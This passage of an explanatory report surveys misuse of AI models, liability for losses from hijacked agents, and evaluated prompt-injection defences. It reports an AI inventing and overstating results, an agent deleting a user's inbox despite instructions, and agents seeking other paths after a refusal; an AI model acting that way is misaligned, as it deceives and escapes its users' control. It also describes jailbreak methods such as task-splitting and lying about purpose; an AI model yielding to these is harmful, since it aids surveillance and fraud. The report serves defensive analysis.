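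The ten surveillance cases from 2026 that Anthropic reported include finished products. A consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude for most of the engineering on a system for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that function. In Iran, a security unit built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks.

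Another user, who wrote in Chinese and knew no Arabic, tried to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude analysed chat messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people who were short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang. It then drafted approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation, but it had already helped with much of the rest.

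### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

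The group misrepresented its purpose to Claude and split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to review the results.

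Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed and volume of the activity but hasn't published the calculation. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group used AI agents in 2026 to rewrite its malware when security software recognised it, until the malware escaped detection. The group also copied conversations in bulk from its targets' WhatsApp accounts and suppressed the read receipts that might have alerted them.

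### How many cases needed a jailbreak?

The table sorts 20 of these cases: six of spam and fraud, two of espionage, and twelve of surveillance (Anthropic's ten, plus OpenAI's two requests for monitoring systems).

| What the company describes | Spam and fraud | Surveillance and espionage |
|---|---|---|
| The user overcame a refusal, lied about the purpose or split up a task to hide it | 0 | 3 |
| Each request looked ordinary | 5 | 1 |
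| Some requests were openly suspicious, with no reported workaround | 1 | 10 |

The three cases in the first row involved a jailbreak or something close to it. One is the 2025 espionage campaign. In another, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to Chinese security services, but after further prompting it wrote guidance naming ten private citizens to "control". In the third, a user built spying software aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the work came in small pieces.

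The cases with ordinary requests were AkiraBot, Google's phishing case, the dating apps, the two translation scams and the user who wanted promotional material for a monitoring tool. A provider can't refuse all requests for translation, web design and advertising without losing its honest customers. So the published cases give little reason to think that better resistance to jailbreaks would do much to prevent fraud.

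The largest group of cases reflects less well on the providers. The Poipet scammers generated images of forged passports. One user had Claude compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhists that noted "exploitable leverage". Another openly told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the case of the ten citizens, where one user got help across many sessions without any intervention.

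This sorting relies on the companies' descriptions, since they publish few prompts. Three is also a minimum, because Anthropic says that the users in all ten surveillance cases tried to get around its controls, but for most of them it doesn't explain whether they manipulated Claude or just hid their location. Other users have also made piecemeal requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* mentions Russian-speaking users who asked ChatGPT for parts of malware after it had blocked direct requests.

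### Cheaper schemes or new ones?

OpenAI said in October 2025, according to CyberScoop, that banned users had repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new operations around it. The fraud cases mostly fit this pattern. Outsider's customers already had hundreds of templates, and AkiraBot's maker was sending spam before adding a language model. Even the 2025 espionage campaign relied mainly on standard, freely available hacking tools. Fraud that is cheaper to run can still do more harm, particularly since AI-written scams have fooled people in experiments.

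There is also evidence that assistants let some people run operations they could not otherwise have staffed. The dating studio's 2.36 million messages come to about 170,000 a day. Someone who typed one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people typing every day. In the Syrian case, Claude replaced an interpreter who knew the local dialect. The Malian consultant did the work of an engineering team. During the espionage campaign, Claude carried out several operations per second, which no human hacker could match.

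The claim that misuse would have been impossible without AI is too strong for most of what states did, because an intelligence service can usually hire interpreters and can buy surveillance software. One of Anthropic's cases involved a company that, according to journalists in 2023, already sold such software. The claim is more plausible for a lone consultant or a small studio, for whom a large enough saving decides whether the project happens. No provider has shown what the same users would have achieved without an assistant, so it is unclear from the reports how much difference it made.

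### What the reports leave out

Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse." Its 2026 report has ten surveillance cases and only one about scams, which reflects what the company thought worth publishing. Routine fraud is probably much more common. The 20 cases in the table therefore can't show what share of all misuse involves a jailbreak.

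OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, and that ChatGPT handles millions of these checks a month. If both figures count interactions, they imply at least hundreds of thousands of fraudulent interactions a month, and OpenAI can count only those it recognises.

Each provider sees only its own part of an operation. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its paid workers, and a third model for pictures. Anthropic had to share its findings before the other companies could act on their parts.

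When people run an open-weight model, which they can download to their own computers, there may be no provider monitoring its use. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models of this kind. The Malian surveillance system also runs on a local model, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the software but didn't shut down the system.

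## What users lose, and who is answerable

Providers' reports describe the people who misuse assistants in much more detail than the victims. The harms can be sorted by what the victim loses, and the evidence is much better for some losses than for others.

| What the person loses | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Observed | Bankrbot sends a thief about $150,000 in tokens from Grok's wallet |
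| Control of an account | Observed with victims | Strangers reset Instagram passwords through Meta's support assistant |
| Private information | Mostly demonstrated on test accounts | ShadowLeak takes a home address from a Gmail inbox |
| Reliable advice | Attempts observed, losses only argued for | Companies plant favourable memories through summary buttons |
| Standing with other people | Demonstrated in tests | OpenAI's agent sends a resignation letter in the user's name |

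The stolen tokens were in a wallet attached to a chatbot's account, so even that theft doesn't show an ordinary person losing savings through a hijacked agent. The malware in Nx carried out the one real theft of private information, but it also collected passwords without any assistant's help.

Losses from bad advice are the hardest to establish. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, treats the marketers' planted memories as realised harm because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts, but an attempt does not show that a user lost anything. Someone who follows a poisoned recommendation may still get a good product, and users who get a bad one will rarely trace it back to a button they clicked months earlier.

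### What the complaint figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The bureau marked 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, or 39% of the AI-related losses.

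A complaint gets this label if it mentions AI at all, whether the AI was a chatbot, a cloned voice or a fake celebrity video. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the losses, or 71%. There is no category for hijacked assistants, and each complaint gets only one crime type. A theft through a hijacked agent might be filed under card fraud or personal data breach, and it would get the AI label only if the complaint mentioned AI.

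Many victims don't know that AI played a part. Only 803 of the 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing mention it, about one in 240. This low share probably reflects what victims can detect more than how often criminals use AI to write their messages. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. It didn't label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show a trend.

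Britain's national agency Report Fraud recorded a 370% increase in reports in which AI was identified as enabling the fraud, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the security think tank RUSI. Some of that increase may come from victims and staff who have learned to look for AI.

British banks classify fraud losses by whether the account holder authorised the payment, regardless of whether an AI assistant was involved. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that 2025 losses were £703.4 million from unauthorised fraud and £576.4 million from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades victims to transfer the money themselves.

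Surveys could find unreported losses, but only those that victims noticed. Digital Transactions, a payments publication, cites a survey in which the vendor Darwinium asked fraud and risk leaders who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. The AI provider was named by 39%, the customer by 20%, the merchant by 14% and the bank by 11%. These professionals' opinions don't show how many users have lost anything or how worried users are.

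### Did the user authorise the payment?

Who bears the loss depends largely on whether the bank classes the payment as authorised. UK banks refund almost all losses from unauthorised payments, but in 2025 they returned only 61% of losses from authorised ones, according to the consultancy Neopay. If someone hijacks an agent and makes it pay a thief, the user's refund may depend on whether the law treats the payment as authorised by the user.

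In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and many other electronic payments from consumer accounts. *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else initiates without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. The bank must refund it, less a limited amount that the consumer may have to bear. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts that amount at up to $500 for debit cards and typically $50 for credit cards, which come under a separate law.

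However, consumers who give someone their card or login are responsible for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop accepting them, unless the person obtained the card or login through fraud or robbery.

Suppose a shopping agent reads a planted instruction and pays a thief. The bank can argue that the exclusion applies because the user gave the agent the login. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls such disputes "largely settled". It says users who give their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

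The user can reply that it was really the thief who initiated the payment, and that the user never gave the thief anything. One of the CFPB's examples gives this some support. If a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays from the mobile wallet, the transfer is unauthorised, even though the consumer set up the wallet willingly. But that fraudster operates the wallet directly, whereas a planted instruction works through an agent that still has the user's permission to pay.

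Under the current wording, the bank probably has the better argument. But the regulator last updated this part of its guidance in 2021, before such agents were on the market. Goodwin's own example is also an agent that books a flight with too short a connection, not one that follows a criminal's instructions. What the thief makes the agent buy could matter too. Unit 42 found a web page with instructions for agents to buy running shoes. If the shoes arrive, the bank can argue that the user received a benefit, and a payment that benefits the user doesn't meet the definition of unauthorised.

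A consumer's carelessness does not increase their liability for an unauthorised transfer, so a bank can't refuse a refund just because the user trusted an agent too readily. A contract also can't take away rights that the Act provides.

The second rule matters because banks are changing their terms. Since November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo's customers have been responsible for what their AI agents do in their accounts, including the agents' mistakes, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*. Such a term can't make a customer pay for a transfer the Act classes as unauthorised, but the bank may cite it as evidence that the customer gave the agent authority. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

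How much users lose also depends on how they pay. Credit card users can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. People who pay in cryptocurrency may have much less protection. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that federal law may not cover some crypto transactions, and that agents looking for lower fees may choose these transactions for their users.

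### A deceived agent in British and EU law

UK law treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Coyle (2026) argues in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that a payment may remain authorised even if a fraudster deceived the AI agent that made it.

As a second protection, UK banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud up to £85,000 since October 2024. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that no other country requires this. But the scheme is meant for people whom a criminal deceived, and in these attacks the criminal manipulates the software instead. Coyle warns that neither set of rules could end up covering such losses.

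How much of a stolen £1,000 a user gets back depends on which rules cover the payment. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund the full amount unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer. If the scheme for deceived payers applies, the user gets £900, after the £100 excess mentioned in the Payment Systems Regulator's data notes. If the payment was authorised but the scheme does not cover a deceived agent, the user gets nothing under either set of rules.

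The British government has not settled who is answerable for payments made by AI agents. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating for such payments.

The EU's new payment rules may favour the user more. If a fraudster "initiates or changes a transaction", it will count as unauthorised and the payment provider will be liable for the full amount, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. This test depends on what the fraudster did, not on who had the login. Courts may have to decide whether someone who plants a sentence on a web page has initiated a payment. The law firm Dudkowiak expects the rules to apply from 2028.

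### When the loss is data or advice

Nobody can undo the leak of a mailbox the way a bank can refund money, so the victim is mainly owed notice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the organisation in charge of the data to report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about them, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. US states have their own notification laws. Leaks that the organisation doesn't notice go unreported.

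The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that under data protection law, primary liability typically falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides how personal data is used. A supplier that acts outside its authority may also become liable as a controller. So if a company's mail assistant leaks customers' data, the company would normally answer for it first, even if another firm built the assistant.

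Much the same applies to advice from a company's own chatbot. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's competition authority, the CMA, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is for businesses that use agents to deal with consumers, so it doesn't settle who is liable when a consumer's own shopping agent goes wrong.

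Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Software that screens job applications is in this class, so the duty is relevant to a recruiter's tool that a hidden line in a CV can mislead. The duty usually doesn't cover an ordinary mail or shopping assistant.

Fines under the Act do not compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective software, but Coyle points out that it excludes pure economic loss, such as money lost through a payment error.

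### Is there no legal framework?

Payment, contract, data protection and consumer law all apply to some of these cases, contrary to the press claim that no legal framework covers them. But legislators wrote most of these rules without agents in mind. HM Treasury acknowledges this about the UK's payment regulations, and in January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association reported that US federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments made by agents.

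The rules leave some disputes open. Goodwin considers the division of risk between banks and customers "sufficiently clear", but finds no settled answer for disputes between users and the companies that supply their agents. Those disputes depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The existing legal framework may well leave many American users with the loss.

A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. The agent's operator is more likely to have a record of the conversation, so users may need evidence from the company they are complaining about. Visa now requires companies that offer payments by agents to verify users' instructions and keep records, according to Goodwin.

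### Who should pay

The argument for leaving the loss with users is that they chose to give an agent access, and that a bank can't vet every agent its customers connect. But users usually can't see the attack. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, adds that people would struggle to trust agents if they bore the risk of every payment the system technically permitted.

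Blaming only the attacker leaves the user with the loss whenever the attacker is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, even though it seems fair because nobody else intended the theft.

A provider sees attacks on many operators and can train its model to resist planted instructions. However, it may not know whether an operator has connected the model to a game or a bank account, and no known training removes the weakness completely.

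The operator is the best candidate to compensate the user first for theft, with a claim against the provider if the model was less secure than promised. Operators decide what their agents may do, and they can restrict how much an agent may send and to whom. They can also add ordinary checks like the ones that Meta and Bankr admit were not working. The main objection, raised by Ashfords, is that making the company behind an agent liable for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. That concern is serious for disappointing purchases, which are common and hard to judge, but weaker for theft, because operators can reduce their exposure by restricting payments.

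Making a company pay won't necessarily reduce fraud. In the first year of the new rules, British banks reimbursed 88% of the authorised fraud losses covered, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, yet total authorised fraud losses rose by 19% in 2025. Many of these scams start on platforms such as Meta's, which the banks don't control. Liability is more likely to prevent fraud if it falls on a company that could have stopped it.

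## Which protective measures work, and how far

Specialists disagree about how effective defences against prompt injection can become. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that the problem may never go away completely. Developers can train a model to favour genuine instructions, mark outside text as data or scan it for attacks. In his view, all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction, so they make attacks less likely to work but can't rule them out.

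The reply is that a system can be safe even with an unsafe model. If ordinary software controls which tools an assistant may use, a deceived assistant can do only what that software allows. David C himself recommends such limits, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how useful an assistant remains under them.

One simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger can't open an employee's files, so a model reading the stranger's e-mail shouldn't be able to either. This rule would have prevented the EchoLeak and Superhuman leaks. Applied strictly, it would also prevent an agent from looking up a customer's order after reading the customer's complaint, unless the customer had logged in. No permission system stops an assistant from repeating a false phone number, because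 the assistant is meant to answer questions.

### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI has tried to make its models follow the ranking of system, operator, user and tool messages more reliably. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking as a procedure. The model starts with every possible reply and works down from the highest-ranked message, keeping only the replies that satisfy each new instruction. If an instruction would leave no replies, the model ignores it.

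Researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as obeying a rule to keep a PIN secret. To get GPT-5-Mini to break the rule, a second model wrote messages that ranked below it in authority. The second model tested these messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them, so the attacks got harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improved.

The company then paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When another copy of the model also checked each answer, the rate fell to 7.1%. The assignments used the same kinds of task as the training, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. The share of planted-instruction attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed test, but only from 88%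 to 91% on an outside benchmark.

The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model on typical ChatGPT questions, it won 66% of the time, down from 71% without the training. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed.

Training a model to resist attacks can greatly reduce its ability to complete ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier training methods on a small Llama model. Both stopped all the fixed attacks, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 35% to 18% with one method and to 24% with the other. A later method raised the completion rate of a larger Llama model from 60% to 78%, largely because it also taught the model to write tool requests correctly. Attackers who adapted to this method still succeeded in 25% of cases.

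### Detecting or removing suspicious text

A detector scans outside text before the agent uses it and removes or blocks anything that looks like an attack. In tests by He and colleagues with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard, a classifier of this kind, let through fewer than 1% of fixed attacks. But the agent completed only 35% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% without a defence. With PromptArmor, which uses a general language model to remove planted instructions, slightly fewer attacks got through and the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks.

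In tests on the open model gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that PromptGuard-2, a more cautious detector, did not reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks but still let 20.5% of attacks succeed, compared with 48.3% with no defence. It also deleted entire messages that contained attacks, including facts the agent needed. As a result, the agent under attack completed 31% of its users' tasks with the filter, compared with 55% without it.

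David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, but suggests marking outside text as data to make attacks harder. One such method did not help when He and colleagues tested it on Gemini, where 18.3% of attacks succeeded with the marking and 16.9% without it.

On GitHub, removing text that the site doesn't display to people worked better than trying to judge what the text means. When Nakibly and Babo removed it, the one model that had followed the instructions in some of the 43 real attacks no longer followed any. This measure can't stop an attack written in visible text. It also removes the harmless hidden notes that projects leave for their own agents, so those projects would need another way to provide them.

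### Changing the model's internal activity

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, developed CounterSteer to weaken the model's tendency to treat outside text as a command. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. He compared runs in which a model followed a planted instruction with matching runs in which it didn't, and calculated the average difference in these numbers. CounterSteer subtracts a fixed amount of that difference from every token in a tool's result:

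new activity = h − ασd, rescaled to the original length of h

Here h is the original activity, d is the direction of the difference, σ is how much activity normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength. CounterSteer applies this to all tool results, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

On five open models, the measure cut the attack success rate from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, while the agents kept 93–100% of their usual success on ordinary tasks. Against an attacker that kept revising its text, it cut the rate from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. Performance fell more on tasks that require close reasoning about outside text. When Russinovich put multiple-choice questions inside a tool result, gpt-oss-20b's score dropped by 10.8 percentage points.

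CounterSteer is much weaker when the planted text changes a detail of something the user did ask for, such as the recipient of a payment. These attacks succeeded in 13 of 18 test cases. CounterSteer edits only the tool's result, but the model tends to repeat the false detail in its reasoning and then use it.

The results also complicate the role-confusion explanation that Ye and colleagues proposed. On gpt-oss-20b, as in their work, attacks were more likely to succeed when the model's internal activity represented the planted text as coming from a user. On Qwen3-30B this didn't predict success, so each model needs its own correction. Applying one requires access to the model's internals, which most businesses that rent a closed model don't have.

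### Checking why an agent wants to act

He and colleagues' system, AttriGuard, tests whether outside text caused an agent's action, rather than how suspicious the text looks. When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns that step with the same history but rewrites the outside material so that commands become descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send the report. If the agent proposes much the same call again, the user's request probably explains it, and AttriGuard lets it through. If not, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

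No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard on the AgentDojo tests. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked, saw its decisions and had 200 tries per case succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on a Llama model. With so few cases, the true rate on Gemini could be from about 3% to 16%.

The second run increased Gemini's time per task from 11 seconds to 32. Gemini completed more ordinary tasks than before, while the Llama model completed fewer.

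He and colleagues excluded attacks that need no tool, so their results don't cover false alerts in a summary. They also excluded cases in which the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to do everything on a shared to-do list. If a stranger adds a dangerous item to that list, carrying it out follows from the user's request.

### Fixing the plan before reading

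CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google and ETH Zurich, comes closest to staying safe even when its model is deceived. It plans a task's steps from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside material, so an e-mail the agent opens later can't add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger.

In He and colleagues' tests, no fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the system completed only 38% of ordinary tasks and took almost three minutes per task. Many requests can't be fully planned in advance. An agent asked to sort out a delayed order, for instance, may have to read the shop's reply before it knows what to do next. IPIGuard, a looser design, lets the agent make reading requests that weren't in its plan. It completed 74% of tasks, more than the undefended agent, and 3.4% of attacks against it succeeded.

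Published defences have often scored worse against attackers who adapt to them. The table uses He and colleagues' results to compare several defences on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Seconds per task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | Not tested | 58% | 11 |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 18.3% | Not tested | 57% | 13 |
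| Classifier (PIGuard) | 0.9% | 52% | 35% | 7 |
| Model that removes instructions (PromptArmor) | 0.5% | 30% | 54% | 21 |
| Second run (AttriGuard) | 0% | 7% | 67% | 32 |
| Looser plan (IPIGuard) | 3.4% | Not tested | 74% | 103 |
| Fixed plan (CaMeL) | 0% | Not tested | 38% | 165 |

AttriGuard's developers ran this comparison, and they used a stricter setting of AttriGuard for the adaptive attacks than for the other columns. On another model, that setting reduced the share of tasks completed by about three percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model by now. A stronger model might make better plans and lose fewer completed tasks under CaMeL, but we can't tell from these tests.

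A fixed plan also leaves some attacks possible. If the plan is to read a bill and pay it, a false line on the bill can still change the amount paid. Russinovich notes that CaMeL was not designed to prevent this.

### Why more defences can be worse

Security advice often recommends several layers of protection. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 arrangements of 13 defences, used singly or in stacks of up to four. The undefended agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of attacks on it succeeded.

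Two simple defences used together let 0.4% of attacks succeed. One marked where outside text began and ended, and the other limited the agent to tools relevant to the task. With both in place, the agent still completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks and used 40% fewer tokens. One combination of four defences stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 tasks. Against attacks written for each combination, the four defences did no better than the two, and both combinations failed 8% of the time.

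Most of the stack's failures came from defences interfering with each other. In another combination, one defence added characters to outside text, including a file's number, so the agent couldn't find the file. Another defence reworded a message that the user had wanted sent exactly as written. When Chen and colleagues changed the four-defence stack to track where information came from, it completed 35% of tasks, a large improvement, and still no fixed attack succeeded. The simple pair completed more than twice as many tasks.

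### What people approve

Many products ask the user before an agent sends, pays or deletes something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was away.

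| How permission worked | Out-of-task actions people approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 40% | 60% |
| A model cleared some actions and asked about the rest | 46% | 54% |
| The person wrote standing rules first | 67% | 40% |

The model in the second group referred all seven out-of-task actions to the person, so the failures there came from people's decisions. In the third group, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the actions referred to them. Yan added participants to this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. But the result doesn't support the idea that people protect themselves better when they set their own rules.

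Approval didn't always mean that people had skipped reading the request, since some of the extra actions looked helpful. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The participants also had no money or privacy at stake. The agent overstepped on its own in this study, so the figures may not carry over to a request that a criminal has made to look routine.

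The evidence of careless approval is better for people who use agents with their own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what would happen. Because every report involves a problem, they can't show how often approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

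Even a careful reader may lack the necessary information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action can look harmless by itself but do damage in combination with earlier ones. It also cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the main alternative in commercial agents is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

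### Limits built into products

Software should enforce an agent's limits, because the agent may not follow instructions given in conversation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a restricted mode in which the computer's operating system limits what it can do. Such limits hold regardless of the model's output, provided the barrier has no flaws. Check Point found two flaws in the barriers around ChatGPT's sealed environments.

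Narrow permissions work best when the assistant's job is known in advance. In Russinovich's tests, a filter that tried to pick the right tools for each request stopped every attack but cut gpt-oss-20b's success on ordinary tasks to 11% of its usual level. Chen and colleagues had much better results with a tool filter on Gemini. An operator whose chatbot handles only returns and refunds can choose the few necessary tools itself instead of relying on a filter to guess them.

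The Instagram takeovers showed that identity checks also belong outside the chatbot. A company that relies on such checks needs a slower way to help people who have lost access to their old e-mail address.

Microsoft lets users of its 365 Copilot view saved memories, delete them one by one or turn memory off. Turning it off removes the risk that a planted instruction will persist, but the assistant also loses useful preferences. Deleting a single entry keeps the rest, but this only helps if the user recognises which entry is false.

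Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The references are useful because the user can check them. The explanation is much less reliable because, as He and colleagues warn, a compromised model can generate a plausible but false reason for what it has done.

### Stopping account holders who misuse assistants

These permissions don't help when the account holder is the fraudster. Providers can train models to refuse harmful requests, and better ranking of instructions also helps. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, their trained model gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

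Refusal training that is too crude makes a model less helpful to honest users. The OpenAI team included harmless requests that looked forbidden and penalised the model for refusing them. Without these examples, the model's safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model trained without them could easily refuse a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a con artist.

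Going by the published cases, refusals have more room to improve against surveillance than against fraud, where most of the requests looked ordinary.

Account bans are based on behaviour over time, so they can catch a scam business whose individual requests are innocent. But when misuse is rare, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged accounts are honest. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, a system that catches every scammer but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag about ten honest people for each scammer. Human review can correct many of these mistakes, but it requires staff to read private conversations. A ban also doesn't undo work already delivered, as with the Malian surveillance system.

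Sharing information between companies can expose a scam network, as WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI did, and makes it harder for a banned group to move to a competitor. But if one company flags a legitimate user by mistake, sharing could spread the error to several services. Companies can limit this harm by sharing specific evidence, such as a fraudulent web address, and by checking the evidence they receive before they ban anyone.

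### What users can do now

- Disconnect mailboxes and files that the assistant doesn't need. ShadowLeak could take personal details from Gmail only because the user had connected it.
- Don't call a number or follow a security warning that appears in a summary. Open the company's own app or type its known address. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT have all passed on false warnings in tests, and scammers have got fake phone numbers into real answers.
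- Require approval for payments, outgoing messages and deletions, and check the recipient and amount each time. Altered details were CounterSteer's main weakness, and a fixed plan doesn't catch them all either.
- Turn on two-factor authentication. Intruders could reset passwords on protected Instagram accounts, but couldn't get in.
- Give a shopping agent a credit card with a low limit instead of a bank login or a full crypto wallet. Card users can dispute a purchase, whereas the DRB tokens came back only after negotiation with the thief.
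- Look at the assistant's saved memories after clicking a button that offers an AI summary. Microsoft found 31 companies using such links to plant favourable memories.

### What operators can do now

- Give the agent only the tools its job requires, and reduce its access further while it reads strangers' text. The tool limits in Chen and colleagues' simple pair cost little usefulness, and David C's advice assumes that some attacks will get past the model.
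- Put identity checks, payment caps and lists of permitted recipients in ordinary software. Meta and Bankr both admit that a simple check was missing or not working.
- Remove text that a human reader wouldn't see before passing a page or post to the agent. This stopped every GitHub attack that had worked in Nakibly and Babo's replay.
- Test the complete product on ordinary tasks as well as attacks, then test it again with attacks written for that product. The four-defence stack looked perfect on fixed attacks, although it had almost stopped working.
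- When a user refuses an action, block other ways of reaching the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents look for another path after a refusal.
- Record what the agent reads and which tools it calls, and investigate failed calls. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so early failures may give a warning that the user never sees.
- Be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and ask the seller for results against adaptive attackers. In He and colleagues' tests, the detector MELON went from 0% to 82% once the attackers adapted.
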